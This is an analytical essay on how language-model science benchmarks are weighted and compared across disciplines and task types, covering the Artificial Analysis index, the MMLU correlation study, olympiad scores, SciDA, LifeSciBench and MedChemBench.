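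The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a general ranking in which science is one part of four. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 averages nine evaluations in four categories of 25% each: knowledge work, coding, science and general. GPQA Diamond is not among the nine. The science category consists of Terminal-Bench-Science, with 15% of the whole index, and the harder part of CritPt, the physics benchmark, with 10%. Terminal-Bench-Science averages over its 70 tasks, so its 15% divides in proportion to the number of tasks:

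| Part of the science category | Tasks | Effective weight in the index |
|---|---|---|
| CritPt, hard subset (physics) | 40 | 10% |
| Life sciences | 19 | 4.1% |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 3.6% |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 3.6% |
| Engineering sciences | 9 | 1.9% |
| Earth sciences | 8 | 1.7% |

A model that passed all eight earth science tasks would score only 1.7 points higher on the index than an otherwise identical model that failed them all. Physics makes up at least 10% of the index. Its full weight also includes an unstated share of the 17 physical sciences tasks, which presumably cover chemistry too.

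These weights are minimums because two tests in the general category also contain some science. They are HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions from HLE, weighted at 10%, and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in 42 topics, weighted at 15%. Artificial Analysis gives no count by subject for either test. If HLE-Diamond kept HLE's subject proportions, chemistry would gain another 0.7% and mathematics 4.1%.

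Using only the hard subset of CritPt also raises the influence of physics without changing its weight. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 of 70 problems that seven frontier models had solved in every one of five attempts. Suppose two models both solve those 30 every time, and one solves 12 of the remaining 40 while the other solves 20. They score 60% and 71% on the full set, 11 points apart, and 30% and 50% on the hard subset, 20 points apart. The subset makes any such gap 1.75 times as large. This is a sensible way to delay saturation, and for strong models it has the same effect on the order as raising the full set's weight from 10% to 17.5% and leaving the other weights unchanged.

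One component of the index, AA-Briefcase, isn't scored as a percentage, so its scores have to be converted. It tests models on office projects and compares them in pairs. Artificial Analysis calculates an Elo rating like those in chess, subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index, as much as three and a half extra tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add as much as seven tasks.

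An overall score can hide large differences between categories. Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of model architectures, calculates a score for each of the four categories. On 2 November 2026, Mistral Large 4 had an overall score of 26.0, with 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. Its science score is half its overall score, but the categories differ in difficulty, so a reader would need its competitors' science scores to judge whether it is unusually bad at science.

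Raschka also warns against comparing totals from different versions of the index, because the evaluations change as well as the models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its judge models in August, scores rose slightly and the order stayed mostly the same. Version 5.0 was a larger change that removed GDPval-AA, an evaluation of professional work. At the start of November, only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a total under the new version.

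### The case for one number

The best argument for a single score is that models good at one subject tend to be good at the others. When that holds, any reasonable average gives nearly the same order. A single score can also support comparisons that a table of fields can't. For example, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one estimate per model, with a confidence interval. The index shows that GPT-4 led all models for about a year from March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

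The largest recent study of how models' scores correlate across subjects is by Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*. They used 4,272 models' answers to 13,232 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge, to calculate each model's score in 56 subjects. Across all pairs of subjects, the median correlation between the models' scores was 0.916, and the lowest was 0.489.

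They also looked for a single ranking that would stand in for all 56. In their statistical model, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = e^(*a*θ + *d*) / (1 + e^(*a*θ + *d*)),

where θ is the model's ability in the subject, *d* is the easiness of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The general ability score is the set of values, one per model, that comes closest on average to the ability scores in all the subjects. Its ranking agreed almost perfectly with the subject rankings in college biology (a rank correlation of 0.997) and astronomy (0.991), and very well in college chemistry (0.964) and college physics (0.928). College mathematics was the exception, at 0.442.

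Some of this agreement comes from the method. To get better estimates for small subjects, such as college physics with 91 questions, Xie and colleagues penalize ability scores that depart from the general ranking. This pulls the subjects toward agreement, and several, such as prehistory, end up with a rank correlation of 1.000. The raw correlations are not affected by this penalty, and they err in the other direction because chance errors in short tests make two subjects look less related than they are. Their median of 0.916 is therefore solid evidence of a strong common factor in this group of models.

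The choice of rule made little difference at the top of the list. The general ranking and a simple average of the 56 subject scores shared 19 of their top 20 models. The model-based ranking gave no weight to about a fifth of the questions, because better models were no more likely to get them right. Models averaged 17.1% on those questions, below the chance level of 25%, and stronger models tended to do slightly worse. Wrong answer keys would produce this pattern, but Xie and colleagues do not check the keys.

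### Does the correlation hold among similar models?

A correlation across thousands of models mostly reflects the difference between weak and strong ones. The models in the MMLU study range from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, and a very small model is worse at both chemistry and history than a very large one. Someone choosing among the top five models doesn't face that range, and the field scores of those five could be nearly unrelated even if the correlation over all models is 0.916.

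A correlation of 0.916 between field scores across all models is compatible with almost no correlation among the leaders, if the leaders are close in general ability. Suppose each field score is the sum of a general ability and an independent field-specific part. A correlation of 0.916 then means that the variance of the field-specific part is about 9% of the variance of general ability. Among models whose general ability has half the original standard deviation, the correlation falls to 0.73 if the field-specific part varies as before. At a fifth of the original standard deviation it is 0.30, and at a tenth it is 0.10.

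The sample isn't quite as varied as its extremes suggest, since half of the models with a known size have around 7 billion parameters. In addition, about 98% of the models are community variants, which people made by further training or merging a small number of published models. Variants of one parent probably share its strengths and weaknesses, so the 4,272 models provide much less evidence than the same number of independently developed models would.

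A model's places in two rankings can differ widely even when the rankings are very highly correlated. With 4,272 models, the rank correlation of 0.991 for astronomy corresponds to a typical difference of about 165 places between a model's astronomy rank and its general rank. For college physics, the typical difference is about 470 places.

Xie and colleagues also required one ordering to fit every subject exactly. Compared with their preferred ranking, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places, and their median rank went from 234 to 1,399. The forced ordering ignored 30% of the questions, up from 20%, and the models that fell had done especially well on the ignored ones. Some of the fall may be justified, because users had already questioned the unusually high scores of one family of variants that dominates the top 20. That does not explain why Qwen2-72B, an official Alibaba release, fell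 from 17th to 734th. The subjects share a strong common factor, but treating it as the only factor fits the data clearly worse.

Calculating the correlations among models of similar strength tests the objection directly. *SciEvalKit*'s 18 models are much closer in strength than those in the MMLU sample, and the nine with the highest overall scores are closer still.

| Pair of fields | All 18 models | Top nine models |
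|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials science | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Chemistry and physics | 0.44 | 0.00 |

The correlation between chemistry and physics scores disappears among the top nine models, as the objection predicts. It is 0.44 across the full set, but GLM-4.5V inflates that figure with a score of zero on CMPhysBench, which is probably a technical fault. Without that model, the correlation is 0.24. Contrary to the objection, chemistry and materials science scores correlate as strongly among the top nine as among all 18, even though the chemistry scores of the top nine differ by less than 10 points.

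With nine models these figures are rough, and a true correlation anywhere between about −0.66 and 0.66 could have produced the zero. Still, the difference between the pairs may come from question format. The chemistry and materials science benchmarks both ask mostly for an option letter, while the physics benchmarks ask for derivations. The MMLU study, which found high correlations, also tested its subjects in a single format, multiple choice. In *SciEvalKit*, the correlation between the knowledge and hypothesis generation groups is −0.19 over all 18 models, which is consistent with this explanation.

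For a chemist choosing between two leading models, a high total made up of multiple-choice science scores is moderately good evidence of how well a model answers multiple-choice chemistry questions, even if none of the benchmarks covers her subfield. A total like *SciEvalKit*'s, which gives three-quarters of its weight to derivations, programs and hypotheses, is a much weaker guide to those questions.

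## Differences between disciplines

A leaderboard could list a separate score for each science, so that a chemist could ignore the total. But scores in different sciences are hard to compare. If a model scores 75% in chemistry and 60% in physics, it may be weaker at physics or the physics questions may be harder, and there is no way to tell which from the percentages alone.

### What a gap between fields can show

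The statistical model that Xie and colleagues fitted to MMLU scores cannot distinguish between language models being better at a discipline and its items being easier. The chance of a correct answer depends on *a*θ + *d*, where θ is a language model's ability, *d* is an item's easiness and *a* is its sharpness. If every language model were one unit better at physics and each physics item's easiness were lower by *a*, every predicted score would stay the same, because *a*(θ + 1) + (*d* − *a*) = *a*θ + *d*. Testing more language models on more items does not resolve this ambiguity.

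A change in the order of models between disciplines is better evidence of a difference in ability than a gap in scores. If physics items are harder, every model loses points, but the better model should stay ahead. If one model leads in chemistry and another leads in physics, difficulty alone can't explain it, although a grader that fails on one model's answers could. Human scores on the same items help too, because they show how hard the items are for people who know the field. Testers can also use matched items, which test the same science but differ in one feature, such as the numbers in a problem.

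When one model leads in every field but by varying margins, the differences are harder to interpret. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that anyone can download on questions in 12 areas of the US school science standards. On the high school questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored between 98% and 100% in every area. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, scored 96% on human effects on the Earth and 66% on the Earth's place in the universe, which covers stars and the solar system.

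The large model's lead is therefore 2 points in one area and 34 in astronomy. This does not show that the small model is especially weak in astronomy. The astronomy questions may be harder, since the other small model in the study also did poorly on them, at 75%. The large model scores too close to 100% for harder questions to lower its score much.

### Comparison with people

Zhao and colleagues list the gold medal threshold and the best human score for the three international science olympiads below, counting only the theory exams in physics and chemistry. The table gives all scores as percentages of the available points.

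| | Physics 2025 | Chemistry 2025 | Biology 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold threshold | 78.0 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| Best human | 97.3 | 95.2 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5 | 72.7 | 53.0 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.3 | 61.2 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 81.6 | 95.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 19 points lower in chemistry than in physics, but nearly all of that gap comes from the chemistry exam being harder. The gold threshold is 17 points lower in chemistry, and the model narrowly clears it in both subjects.

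How much Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance differs between disciplines depends on which people it is compared with. It scores about 20 points above the gold threshold in both physics and chemistry, which suggests no difference between the two. Compared with the best human, it is 1 point ahead in physics, 8 points ahead in biology and 14 points behind in chemistry. The comparison with the best human is probably more informative for a model this strong, because a physics score of 98% leaves little room for a larger margin over the threshold. Of the 14 recent models that Zhao and colleagues tested, seven beat the best human in biology and none did in chemistry.

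These baselines are limited because they assume that gold medalists in the three subjects are about equally good at them, and because the biology contest is two years older than the others. Most suites have no comparable baselines, so a reader cannot make even this rough adjustment.

### Where the order of models changes

In *ATLAS*, GPT-5 led in mathematics and all five natural sciences (physics, chemistry, biology, earth science and materials science). xAI's Grok 4 led in computer science by a wide margin, although it came third overall with 34.1% to GPT-5's 42.9%. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came second in mathematics but near the bottom in most other subjects. The ranking changed most clearly in mathematics and computer science.

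The rankings below first place are less certain. The developers regraded some answers with a Qwen judge model instead of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's o3 lost 5.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3.6 and Grok 4 lost 2.2, which moved o3 from first of the three to last. A difference of two or three points between these models in one subject could easily come from the choice of judge. Grok 4 also hit the length limit on 10.4% of its responses, compared with 1.6% for o3, which presumably lowered its scores most in subjects with long derivations.

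Zhao and colleagues' olympiad results show a larger reversal between two models from 2026. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro scored 92% in biology and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 77%. In physics, Qwen3.7-Max led in all seven contests and averaged 83% to Seed's 68%. It also led in chemistry, 74% to 67%.

Seed's lead in biology may not reflect knowledge of biology. The 14 biology scores form two groups, seven between 407 and 431 points and seven between 317 and 358. Alibaba's older Qwen3.6-Plus is in the upper group and the newer Qwen3.7-Max is in the lower one, although the newer model does better in physics and chemistry. Differences in knowledge would rarely separate models so cleanly. The split could have occurred because only some models received the exam's figures, since six of the 14 accept only text. But Zhao and colleagues describe their procedure for the older exams as text-only, so this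 explanation is a guess.

### The same problems with new numbers

*SciDA* (Zhou, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models depend on familiar numbers. It contains about 1,000 numerical problems from olympiads, textbooks and private contributors, with the numbers replaced by variables. Each problem has a short program that calculates the answer for any values. Each model solved every problem with its original numbers and then with five random sets of numbers.

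These are the scores for o3. The number of problems per field is worked out from the published percentages.

| Field | Problems | Original numbers | New numbers | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 147 | 82.3% | 49.7% | 33 | 40% |
| Chemistry | 147 | 49.0% | 32.7% | 16 | 33% |
| Mathematics | 339 | 55.2% | 41.7% | 14 | 24% |
| Physics | 334 | 37.4% | 28.3% | 9 | 24% |

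o3 looks 45 points better at biology than at physics with the original numbers, but only 21 points better with new numbers, even though the science is unchanged.

The developers write that mathematics and physics suffer most, which is true of the percentage of the original score lost. On average across the 13 models with scores by field, scores fell by 46% in mathematics, 44% in physics, 42% in biology and 35% in chemistry. The table gives the losses in points, and by that measure the drop was largest in biology for all 13 models. Points are the better measure of how far a published score overstates what a model can do with unfamiliar numbers.

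Part of the remaining gap arises because two-thirds of the biology problems are labeled "easy", compared with about a third in physics. But on the easy problems with new numbers, o3 still scored 53% in biology and 37% in physics. It remains unclear whether "easy" problems are equally hard in both disciplines, which was the original question.

The developers attribute the falls to memorized answers, which probably explain part of them. Arithmetic explains another part. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19 points overall without tools and 12 points when it could run code, so about two-fifths of its loss came from calculation. Memorization also explains the biology result less well than it seems to, because private contributors supplied a larger share of the problems in biology and chemistry than in the other fields, so models should have seen fewer of them. Models may instead have learned shortcuts for standard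 cases, such as the 3:1 ratio in genetics, which stop working when the numbers are unusual.

The order of the models is fairly stable across the natural sciences. With new numbers, o3, DeepSeek-R1, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took the top four places in biology, chemistry and physics. Their order changed, but they stayed within about four points of each other in each field. In mathematics, Claude ranked eighth, down from first in biology. OpenAI's o1 trailed Claude by 13 points in biology but beat it by 11 in mathematics. The entry for o1 has a "code" label that Claude's lacks, so a tool may explain some of o1's advantage.

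### Judging papers and hypotheses

The benchmarks so far have definite answers. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, asked ten models to rate how innovative published papers are, with 50 papers from each of six disciplines. The reference score for a paper is a weighted sum of seven measures. Citations and the prestige of the journal make up 45% of it, so a model does well largely by predicting how much attention a paper received. In the main setup, the models could use nine tools that look up facts such as citation counts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and these are five of the models:

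| Model | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Medicine | Mathematics | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 70.4 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.9 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 42.7 | 51.4 | 48.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 15.8 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 49.8 | 51.6 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.3 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 42.3 | 49.0 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.2 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 13.6 | 9.5 | 13.0 |

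Six of the ten models did best in physics. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro did worst there by a wide margin. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that differences between disciplines depend partly on what each model was trained on.

But Claude Opus 4.8 has the same profile, with a very low score in physics and about 60 in finance, which they attribute to an unstable run. The two cases should be treated the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored exactly zero in physics in another setup, where the models had web search as well as the tools. The tools look up physics papers in NASA's astrophysics database and papers in the other five disciplines in a different one, so a problem with the NASA database, or with how some models handle its output, would affect only physics. Scores by discipline without the tools would help determine whether such a problem caused the low physics scores.

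The strong physics results also call for some caution, because the weights for the seven measures come from an analysis of 998 quantum physics papers and the developers did not repeat it for other disciplines. Which of the other disciplines is hardest depends on the measure. Qwen3.8-Max put chemistry papers in roughly the right order (rank correlation 0.57) and did much worse in medicine (0.31), but its score is lower in chemistry because its ratings there were further from the reference values.

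Changing how models' answers are obtained can reverse the order of the fields. In *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) used the 1,323 papers of ResearchBench, which makes up a quarter of the text score in *SciEvalKit*. For each paper, a model had to pick out the real hypothesis from 16 candidates. They asked GPT-5 to name its top five in order. For seven smaller open models, they ranked the candidates by the probability each model assigned to their text.

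| Discipline | Open models, first choice correct | GPT-5, first choice correct | GPT-5, correct answer in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth science | 42.1% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| Biology | 37.9% | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Chemistry | 34.5% | 6.5% | 31.5% |
| Astronomy | 30.8% | 19.5% | 48.8% |
| Physics | 21.0% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
| Materials science | 18.8% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| Random guessing | 6.3% | 6.3% | 31.3% |

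Earth science was the second-easiest of the 12 disciplines for the open models and the hardest for GPT-5. Across all 12, the correlation between the open models' first-choice scores and GPT-5's is about −0.6. The papers and candidates were the same for both, so the difficulty of the science can't explain both sets of scores.

Rajwal and colleagues point out that GPT-5's small lead over the open models in physics and materials science is within the range of chance, with roughly 110 to 125 papers per discipline. But GPT-5's scores vary between disciplines by far more than chance would explain. It had the real hypothesis in its top five for 57.5% of the materials science papers but only 18.5% of the earth science papers, well below what guessing would give. Something in the earth science candidates apparently made the real hypothesis look worse than the false ones. The open models may have the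 opposite problem and rank the real hypotheses too high, because experts wrote them and the text may be more fluent.

### Within chemistry and the earth sciences

Scores vary as much within a discipline as between disciplines. In chemistry, the models that Zhao and colleagues tested averaged 86.6% on analytical chemistry and spectroscopy, 78.4% on physical chemistry, 71.8% on the structures of organic molecules, and 34.7% on stereochemistry. There are no human scores by topic, so the low stereochemistry score might just reflect harder questions.

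In one failure, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to work out the three-dimensional arrangement of the product of an aldol reaction, which joins two carbon fragments. It described the standard mechanism fluently, but applied it to the wrong kind of starting material and put the chemical groups in the wrong places. It got 0 of 15 points for the intermediate arrangement and 0 of 4 for the product. This looks like a failure to apply known chemistry to a particular molecule.

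In earth science, scores depend more on the benchmark than on the model. The best model in *SciEvalKit* scored 82% on two text benchmarks in earth science. In *OmniEarth-Bench* (2025), where models interpret observational data such as images of the atmosphere, oceans and ice, no model scored above 35%. Some of the models in *SciEvalKit* are newer, which may explain part of the gap, but most of it is probably because answering questions about the Earth is a different task from interpreting observations of it. Neither score measures how good models are at earth science as a whole.

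*EarthSE* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one of the two text benchmarks, sorted 100,000 papers into five parts of the Earth system, such as the atmosphere and the ice sheets, and used GPT-4 to write questions from them. Its 4,133 questions span 114 subdisciplines, far more coverage than any general suite has. Scores are hard to compare across the five parts for two reasons. A small language model chose the type of question to suit each paper, so fields with many numerical papers got more calculations. The team also removed questions that models answered correctly more than 80% of the time, which pushes the scores of the different parts closer together.

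*MSEarth* (2025), which tests models on questions with figures, reports scores by subdiscipline. GPT-4o beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in glaciology, 72.9% to 62.9%, but lost in seismology, 51.6% to 68.6%. These percentages are consistent with 70 glaciology questions and 153 seismology questions, which would make the leads seven and 26 questions. Gemini was almost certainly better on the seismology questions, but GPT-4o's glaciology lead could easily be luck, so it is unclear which model is better there.

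Other subdisciplines in the same results have too few questions for their scores to be useful. The scores are consistent with 11 questions on geomagnetism, four on permafrost, and one on the polar oceans, where nearly every model scored 100%. The results list only the three largest subdisciplines in each branch, so the omitted ones are no larger than those listed.

### Astronomy and materials science

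The evidence on astronomy is limited. Zhao and colleagues found that astrophysics and thermodynamics were models' weakest areas of physics, while scores in mechanics, electromagnetism and modern physics were all between 78% and 84%. The two small models in the school benchmark were also weak on stars and the solar system. The only astronomy benchmark in *SciEvalKit* tests programming, and its top score is doubtful. These results come from different tasks and none has a human baseline, so they don't show that models are weak in astronomy.

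In materials science, how well models appear to do depends on the benchmark. o3 scored 94% on MaScQA, but half of the problems in the newer *FrontierMat* were solved by at most one model. On the hypotheses from ResearchBench, materials science was the hardest discipline for the open models but GPT-5's best by its top-five rate. In *ATLAS*, GPT-5 led in materials science, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, much the same order as in physics.

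### Small differences and no differences

Some tests show little difference between disciplines. In *SurveyGen*, Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2025) had six models write literature surveys on the topics of 120 published ones, 30 each from biology, medicine, psychology and computer science. They compared each result with the human-written survey and tested whether each model's scores differed between disciplines.

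None of the six models showed a significant difference between disciplines in how similar its survey's content was to the human survey's (p = 0.17 to 0.42) or in the share of the human survey's key points it covered (p = 0.12 to 0.40). Every model showed clear differences between disciplines (p < 0.001) in how much exact wording the two surveys shared and in how similar their structures were. These differences probably have more to do with how standardized the writing is in a discipline than with the models' grasp of it.

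On two of the measures, the leading model was also the same in all four disciplines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered the most key points, and Llama 3.1 70B had the most shared wording. A scientist choosing between these models would gain little from separate rankings by discipline.

With 30 surveys per discipline, a comparison of two disciplines would reliably detect only gaps of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so a non-significant result does not rule out a smaller real difference. All six models also covered more key points in computer science and psychology than in biology and medicine. But they wrote about the same 120 topics, so if the computer science and psychology surveys happened to be easier, all six would score higher on them. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than six separate studies would be.

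*Science Prediction Universe* similarly found that, for newer models, the differences between disciplines were no larger than random shuffling often produces. Together with the stable top four in *SciDA*, this makes it likely that the best general models differ less between the natural sciences than a typical table of field scores suggests.

### What might cause the real differences

Developers often attribute a model's weakness in a field to a lack of training data, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. *SciDA* examined wrong answers from o3 and GPT-4o, with up to 50 problems per subject. In mathematics, physics and chemistry, at least two-thirds of the errors were in calculation. In biology, reasoning errors were nearly as common as calculation errors, and the paper suggests that models have seen less biology in training.

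A simpler explanation is that biology problems may need less calculation, so there are fewer chances for calculation errors and reasoning errors make up a larger share. The models also scored highest in biology, which would be odd if it were the field they know least.

*MSEarth* allows a rough test of the effect of extra training. It reports scores for two versions of a small Chinese model, Intern-S1-mini, and the name of one suggests that it had extra training on the benchmark's kind of data. That version scored about 3 points higher in each of the four larger subdisciplines. The subdisciplines kept their order, with geomagnetism still about 25 points above tectonics. Extra training on a field seems to help somewhat, but here it did not remove the differences between subdisciplines. The Intern models' scores don't fit the small question counts that the other models' scores imply, so the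 testers may have run the Intern models differently.

Figures and molecular structures are a better-supported cause, at least in chemistry. Zhao and colleagues found that models earned 83.1% of the points on chemistry questions without figures and 63.3% on those with them. In physics, they earned 79.7% and 77.6%. The models did better in chemistry than in physics on questions without figures but 14 points worse on questions with them, so which subject a model seems better at depends on how many figures the exam has.

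Questions with figures might also be harder for other reasons. To check, the team gave 12 models the same 12 questions, four per science, in three versions. The models scored 72.8% with the original image, 71.7% with a careful description of it in words, and 49.9% with neither. A good description therefore provided most of the benefit of the image. Chemistry was the exception, with scores 5 points higher for the image than for the description (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 9.6). A molecule's arrangement is easier to draw than to describe, which affects both reading the question and writing the answer. But the chemistry result comes from only four questions.

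Protein sequences may cause similar trouble, but the only relevant results, from ProteinLMBench, are a poor test because the lowest scores probably come from grading failures.

Refusals are the least studied cause of differences between disciplines. AI companies train models to avoid helping with dangerous work in biology and chemistry, so a harmless question about a toxin could trigger a refusal that a question about orbits would not. Schroeder and colleagues score refusals as wrong but also report the refusal rate separately, so readers can tell refusals from wrong answers. Most suites don't report refusals separately.

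In tests by Gao and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 returned usable ratings for only 269 of the 300 papers when run without tools, and the failures affected papers in biology, medicine and chemistry. The developers blame the software that connected them to the models, which sometimes returned empty responses or limited the number of requests. But most of the other models completed all 300 papers over the same connection, and rerunning the failed cases did not recover them, as it normally would after a temporary limit. These facts suggest that a safety filter may have caused the failures.

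Gao and colleagues left the 31 failed papers out of the averages. If all 31 were in biology, medicine and chemistry, they would be about a fifth of the 150 papers in those disciplines. In a suite that counts missing answers as wrong, losing that share would lower a score of 80% to about 63% in those three disciplines and leave physics unchanged.

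## Differences between task types

A model's scores can vary far more between task types than between sciences. On FrontierScience, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad items and 25% on the research items, while Wang and colleagues found little difference between the three sciences within each set. Its average over all 160 public items would be 57.5%, which is a poor guide to its performance on either kind of problem.

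### Olympiad problems and research problems

The task type also changes which science looks hardest. Physics and biology swap places between the two sets, with models scoring lowest in biology on the olympiad set and lowest in physics on the research set.

Models also rank differently on the two sets. GPT-5.2 led on the olympiad items, but on the research items it only tied with the older GPT-5, which beat the newer GPT-5.1. Progress on short problems with definite answers did not reliably carry over to the longer ones.

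More reasoning time also raised GPT-5.2's research score, from 18% to 25%. But OpenAI's o3 did slightly worse on the research items at high effort than at medium, so more reasoning time does not reliably close the gap.

### Text questions and image questions

*SciEvalKit* ranks models separately on text and on images. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came second of 18 models on text and last of 15 on images. A meteorologist who used the text ranking to choose a model for reading weather charts could therefore end up with the one ranked last on images.

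Alibaba also makes a model for images, Qwen3-VL, and Qwen3-Max may have come last because it received the image questions without the images. That would matter just as much to the meteorologist, but the ranking wouldn't measure what the model knows about weather.

The rankings also differ in the sciences they cover. The image ranking in the first release uses three benchmarks: MSEarth for earth science, SLAKE for medical scans, and *Scientists' First Exam*, which covers five fields. None of them has a physics section, whereas physics makes up a quarter of the text score. A model that is good at derivations would therefore rank lower on images than on text, even if it could read figures well.

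AstroVisBench, the astronomy programming test, could arguably count as either a text or an image benchmark. The developers label it an image benchmark in their overview but count its score toward the text ranking. Qwen3-Max ranks second on text because of its unusually high score on this test.

### Research tasks in the life sciences

Several suites from 2026 test models on the kind of work scientists do with their own data. The largest, described in OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), has 750 tasks by 173 scientists with experience in biotechnology or pharmaceutical companies. Each task resembles a request to a knowledgeable colleague, and 53% come with material the model must use, such as gel images, spreadsheets or DNA sequences. A grader scores each response against a rubric with 25 criteria on average, and a response passes if it earns at least 70% of the points.

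OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a model specialized for the life sciences, passed 36.1% of the tasks, and the general model GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%. Their pass rates varied a great deal with the kind of task:

| Tasks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 25.7% | 36.1% |
| Text only | 29.9% | 45.1% |
| With files or links | 21.9% | 28.1% |
| Translation (from laboratory results to patients) | 36.8% | 57.7% |
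| Scientific communication (9 tasks) | 56.3% | 71.1% |
| Design, optimization and prediction | – | 30.7% |
| Analysis | – | 30.3% |
| Answer is a sequence or structure | – | 24.0% |
| Answer is a number | – | 14.8% |

GPT-Rosalind leads GPT-5.5 by 15 points on text-only tasks and by 6 points on tasks with files or links. A text-only suite would greatly overstate the specialized model's advantage for a scientist whose questions usually come with data. So would a suite heavy on translation tasks, where its lead is 21 points.

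The drop on tasks with files doesn't cleanly measure how well models read files, because these are different tasks from the ones without files and may also need more steps or more calculation. Zhao and colleagues' matched test, which used olympiad questions with and without images, was better designed to answer this question but had only 12 questions. OpenAI's analysis of the failures suggests that files are part of the cause, since models struggled to extract information from complex figures and long sequence files and to use it in the final answer.

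Overall rank also hides which tasks each model is good at. Liu, Ho and colleagues, in *LifeSciBench*, the accompanying paper, tested five models:

| Model | Average share of rubric points | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind had the highest average score on 386 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the sole leader on 214. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 or Grok 4.3 was the sole leader on at most 150, even though GPT-5.5 ranks above Gemini on both overall measures. GPT-5.5 is seldom the best model on a task, probably because its strengths are similar to those of GPT-Rosalind, which comes from the same company. Gemini's wins came more often on difficult tasks that required an exact output, such as a DNA construct. A laboratory that already uses GPT-Rosalind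 would likely gain more by adding Gemini 3.1 Pro than by adding GPT-5.5, despite GPT-5.5's higher rank.

### Routine laboratory data

OpenAI published a second life science benchmark, BioBasicsBench, on 6 November 2026. It has 100 routine tasks from *wet labs*, where biologists work with physical samples. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that OpenAI created the benchmark because the charts and images in existing benchmarks were selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

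According to DeepTech深科技's Chinese report on the benchmark, *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), OpenAI built the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, an enzyme design company. Models receive images of gels and plates of bacterial colonies, along with micrographs and instrument readings. The benchmark usefully complements *Scientists' First Exam*, which uses clean images rendered from databases, because a model that reads a tidy protein diagram well may still misread a smeared gel.

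The earlier BixBench asks for analyses of biological datasets, and Liu and colleagues describe it as mostly saturated. BixBench3 asks agents to reproduce 20 biology papers from the raw data, and the best agents score below 50%. Both involve biology and code, but reproducing a paper requires many more decisions in a row.

Nearly all of these suites cover only the life sciences, so they cannot show whether the same gaps between task types exist in other fields, such as astronomy. Terminal-Bench-Science is an exception. It uses terminal workflows for every science, which makes comparisons between fields more meaningful, but its eight earth science workflows are too few to show much about that field.

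### Interpreting results and choosing what to do next

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 suggest that models are much better at interpreting evidence than at deciding what to do with it.

OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench on 20 November. The benchmark has 99 problems in medicinal chemistry, the design of molecules for use as drugs, and draws on 117 papers and patents. Most problems start partway through a real project and give the model a biological target, the compounds that chemists had already made, and some of the results. *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%.

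The 84.5% combines four abilities: assembling molecular structures, explaining results, ranking and selecting compounds, and predicting properties. Astra scored 95.4% on structures but only about half the credit on selection and on numerical predictions. If the overall score simply pools the credit, these two weaker parts must make up only roughly a quarter of it, because a larger share would lower the total. If they made up half, and Astra did as well on explanations as on structures, the total would be about 73%. For a chemist deciding which compound to make next, the score of about 50% on selection is more relevant than either total.

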